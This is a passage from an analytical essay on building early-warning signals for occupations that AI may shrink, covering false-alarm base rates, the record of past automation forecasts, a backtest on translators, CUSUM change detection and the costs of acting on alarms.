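The event could be a sustained decline, in which an occupation's job volume stays at least 10 percent below that of a comparison group for a whole year. Suppose job volume is set to 100 for both in a base year. If translation falls to 88 and the comparison group to 99, translation is 11 percent behind, which counts if the gap lasts the year. If the comparison group falls to 95 instead, the gap is only 7 percent and doesn't count. This definition includes occupations that AI never helped as well as those past an inflection point, because workers need a warning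 in either case.

The warning also needs a threshold, an action and a time horizon. A training agency might raise an alarm when an occupation's freelance orders have been 8 percent behind for two quarters, and respond by reviewing its courses in that field. It would count the alarm as correct if a sustained decline began within two years.

The 10 percent line is a judgement. A 5 percent line would date translators' decline months earlier in Qiao and colleagues' data, but sampling error could more easily produce a drop that small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that 52,160 interpreters and translators were employed in May 2022, with a relative standard error of 3.1 percent. If two yearly estimates were independent, they would have to differ by nearly 9 percent before sampling error became an unlikely explanation.

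Some occupations also declined steeply before generative AI. To fall 10 percent behind total employment in two years, an occupation has to shrink at a rate of about 36 percent per decade. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article on occupations supposedly at risk from automation gives growth rates for 669 occupations between 1999 and 2018. Between 21 and 79 of them, or 3 to 12 percent, shrank that fast. A warning about AI therefore needs a separate check on the cause, such as whether orders fall most for the tasks that AI does best.

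### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose 40 of 800 occupations enter a sustained decline within two years, and a signal catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 760. It would produce 32 correct alarms and 76 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its alarms would be right. Most alarms would be false even though the signal is fairly accurate, because unaffected occupations are 19 times as common as affected ones.

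Requiring two signals to agree removes most false alarms if the signals are independent, but it also misses 14 of the 40 declines.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Declines caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 32 | 76 | 30% |
| Both of two independent signals | 26 | 8 | 77% |
| Both of two overlapping signals | 29 | 38 | 43% |
| Either of two independent signals | 38 | 144 | 21% |

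In the third row, the second signal is as accurate as the first but repeats half of the first signal's false alarms instead of a tenth. Real signals probably overlap like this. Anthropic found that 97 percent of the tasks it observed people doing with Claude were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for language models. People mostly use AI for what it can do, so usage data partly repeat the results of ability tests. Vacancies and freelance orders also overlap, because a rise in interest rates can reduce both.

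Combining measurements helps more when they disagree. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) compared older exposure scores with US unemployment claims from 2010 to 2020. On average, one score explained only 11 percent of the variation in another. The best single score explained 10.7 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, states and months, while all the scores together explained 29.1 percent. Some of that gain may have little to do with AI, since one of the scores was the share of workers with a degree.

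More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If a monthly check wrongly flags 1 percent of unaffected occupations, and the errors are independent from month to month, about 21 percent of those occupations will be flagged at least once in two years. The 10 percent error rate in the example therefore has to apply to the whole two years rather than to each monthly check.

### How earlier forecasts did

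The best-known forecast is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning experts to judge, for each of 70 occupations, whether computers could do all the work. They then used those judgements and nine job characteristics, such as originality and manual dexterity, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk.

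Customer service representatives scored 0.55, interpreters and translators 0.38, and fine artists, including illustrators, 0.042. The forecast would therefore have given no warning for any of the three groups. It placed illustrators among the safest fifth of occupations, nine years before image generators became publicly available.

*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) compares the forecast with US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Employment of personal care aides, one of the high-risk occupations, nearly doubled to more than 2 million. The exact probabilities predicted growth somewhat better than the high-risk label, but they did not significantly improve predictions once Coelli and Borland accounted for an older distinction between routine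 and non-routine work. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, compared with 11 to 12 percent for other kinds of work.

The result also depended heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 would have put 64 percent of jobs at high risk, and raising it to 0.9 would have put 31 percent there. Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology could replace, however, and did not try to forecast actual employment.

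The scores ranked occupations better over a longer period. Georgieff and Milanez found in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* that over about a decade in 21 countries, employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones. This left high-risk jobs 10 percent behind, but the gap grew far too slowly for a two-year alarm. But the OECD reports that employment grew faster in countries with more jobs at risk. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also cite a South Korean study in which one exposure measure was associated with higher employment.

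Official forecasts use far more information than exposure scores, yet they barely beat simple rules. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012 to 2022 reports that the agency correctly predicted growth or decline for 77 percent of occupational groups. But most occupations grow, so always predicting growth would often be right too. For detailed occupations, the agency's total error was 17.1, compared with 17.8 for a simple mechanical forecast. Its evaluation for 2006 to 2016 found that it had correctly identified which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 57 percent of the time.

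Some individual errors were much larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted its forecasts for 1988 to 2000 into categories from decline to very fast growth. Of 338 occupations, 87 ended up in the predicted category. Twelve either shrank when the agency had predicted very fast growth or grew very fast when it had predicted decline. For translators and interpreters, the agency predicted too few jobs for 2018 (62,200, against an actual 76,100) and probably too many for 2026.

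A forecast is easier to judge if its makers say in advance what would prove it wrong. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) does this for its exposure score. It predicts that the correlation between the score and employment change will strengthen from −0.04 to below −0.15 in official data for May 2025. But a correlation of −0.15 would explain only about 2 percent of the differences in employment change between occupations, too little for the score to serve as a warning about any particular occupation.

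### Testing the signals on translators

Translation has the longest record for testing the warning on past data. The official US count of translators and interpreters was about the same in 2023 as in 2019, then fell 6 percent by 2025. The table shows which measurements would have triggered a warning, and how long before that fall.

| Measurement | Alarm? | Time before the official count fell |
|---|---|---|
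| Use of Google Translate, from 2010 | Yes | About 13 years |
| Frey and Osborne's score, 2013 | No | |
| Online vacancies, 2015 to 2019 | No | |
| Freelance contracts after Google's neural translation, 2016 to 2017 | Yes | At least 6 years |
| Official forecast for 2016 to 2026 | No, it predicted 18% growth | |
| Freelance jobs after ChatGPT, early 2023 | Yes | Up to 2 years |

With a two-year horizon, only the last alarm is correct. The 2010 alarm is too early even if the test uses Llanos-Paredes and Frey's estimate of how many jobs there would have been without machine translation. If the loss they estimate had grown steadily, it would have taken four or five years to reach 10 percent. But for freelancers, the 2016 alarm would have come too late, because the fall in contracts was itself the loss of work.

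The same signals must also give no warning for occupations that kept growing or barely shrank. Growing use of machines without a worker gave the earliest warning for translators, but it would have given false warnings for financial advisers and housekeepers. Automated financial advice has existed since the early 2000s, yet the number of personal financial advisers grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that cheap automated advice may serve people who would never have hired an adviser. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, yet the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent over the same period.

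Experts' lists of threatened jobs were no better at predicting job losses. The same article tracks 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples. Together they grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all jobs. Of the 26 with figures for that decade, only five shrank by more than 10 percent, and the article attributes the declines mostly to causes other than AI. It links the drop in the number of programmers largely to offshoring, and the drop in telemarketers to caller ID and "do not call" lists.

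In another well-known example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that radiologists' prospects over the next five to ten years were quite negative. The number of radiologists rose slightly, from 36,493 that year to 37,068 in 2019. But those figures end before the five years were up, so they don't show whether Hinton was right.

### Detecting a turn

A turn from growth to decline is hard to see while it is happening, because every series has bad quarters. One statistical method for this problem is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories use to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. Each quarter, the analyst subtracts a small allowance for noise from the shortfall and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. In the invented example below, the allowance is 2 points and the alarm sounds when the total passes 10.

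| Quarter | Shortfall against comparison group | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 2 |
| 5 | 6% | 6 |
| 6 | 8% | 12 (alarm) |
| 7 | 10% | 20 |

The single bad quarter at the start doesn't trigger the alarm, but three in a row do. The alarm comes only one quarter before the shortfall reaches 10 percent. Applying the method to a measurement that changes earlier, such as the amount of text that agencies deliver without a translator, could give more notice.

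### Few cases and shifting data

These methods are hard to test mainly because there are few known cases. None of the occupations examined here has a well-established turn from gaining work to losing it because of AI. Even tax preparation, an older candidate, is ambiguous. Employment in the US industry at its February peak rose by 46 percent from 2001 to 2009, when tax software was already common, then fell by 30 percent by 2019. The annual average fell by only 14 percent, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves open whether this was the start of a long decline or a return to earlier levels.

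If a signal correctly predicted four out of five known declines, its success rate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 99 percent. Testing many signals also makes it more likely that a useless one will look reliable by chance. If 20 useless signals each have an even chance of pointing the right way before a decline, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will be right for all five. Researchers therefore need to choose the signals and thresholds using one set of occupations, then test them on other occupations and later years.

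A fair test should also use only the figures available on the date the warning would have been given, because past data look cleaner now than they did then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a new classification in 2010 left 81 of 840 US occupations impossible to compare between 2006 and 2016. Better matching of job titles also changed Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates for young workers.

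Employers can distort any signal that relies on their explanations, because some benefit from blaming AI for job cuts and others from hiding its role. If triggering the alarm meant they had to pay for retraining, they would also have a reason to keep their figures just short of the threshold, perhaps by moving work to a contractor.

Warnings can also change the outcome they predict. If students avoid translation because of a warning, fewer beginners enter the occupation even if clients order as much as before, and a test that counts young translators would wrongly confirm the warning. Counting clients' orders instead avoids this problem. A useful warning may also look false if it leads translators to retrain as medical interpreters before they lose work. To measure this effect, an agency could warn a few randomly chosen regions first and compare them with the rest.

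### The cost of a false or late alarm

Suppose a training agency's programme for one occupation costs $5 million and saves workers and taxpayers $20 million if a decline follows. Acting on an alarm is then worthwhile if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being right. The single signal's alarms are right 30 percent of the time, slightly above that threshold. Acting on all 108 of them would cost $540 million and save $640 million, a net gain of $100 million.

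Waiting for two independent signals would bring a net gain of about $346 million, even with 14 missed declines. But if each timely programme saved more than about $58 million, acting on a single signal would bring a larger gain, because missing a decline would then cost much more than a false alarm.

The risks are different for a student. Someone starting a four-year degree needs to know what the market will be like after graduation, so an alarm that gives two years' notice comes too late to guide the choice, and longer forecasts have a poor record. A student who gives up translation because of an alarm that is probably false could lose a career they would have enjoyed. Adding a second subject, such as law, would do much less harm if the alarm turned out to be wrong.

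The harm from warning a government too late depends on how quickly the occupation shrinks and how easily its workers find other jobs. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* estimates that Swedish workers in declining occupations lost at most about 2 to 5 percent of their earnings between 1985 and 2013. That average includes people who left in good time or kept their jobs, and AI could shrink an occupation much faster. Workers who lose their jobs tend to do worse. Bana (2019), in *Identifying Vulnerable Displaced Workers*, found that losing a job in a shrinking US occupation was associated with lower earnings and longer unemployment.

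A government can match its response to the strength of the evidence. One signal is enough to justify collecting better data or offering career advice, because both are cheap and easy to stop. Closing a university's translation department is expensive to reverse, so it should require several signals with different weaknesses, as well as an actual fall in orders.
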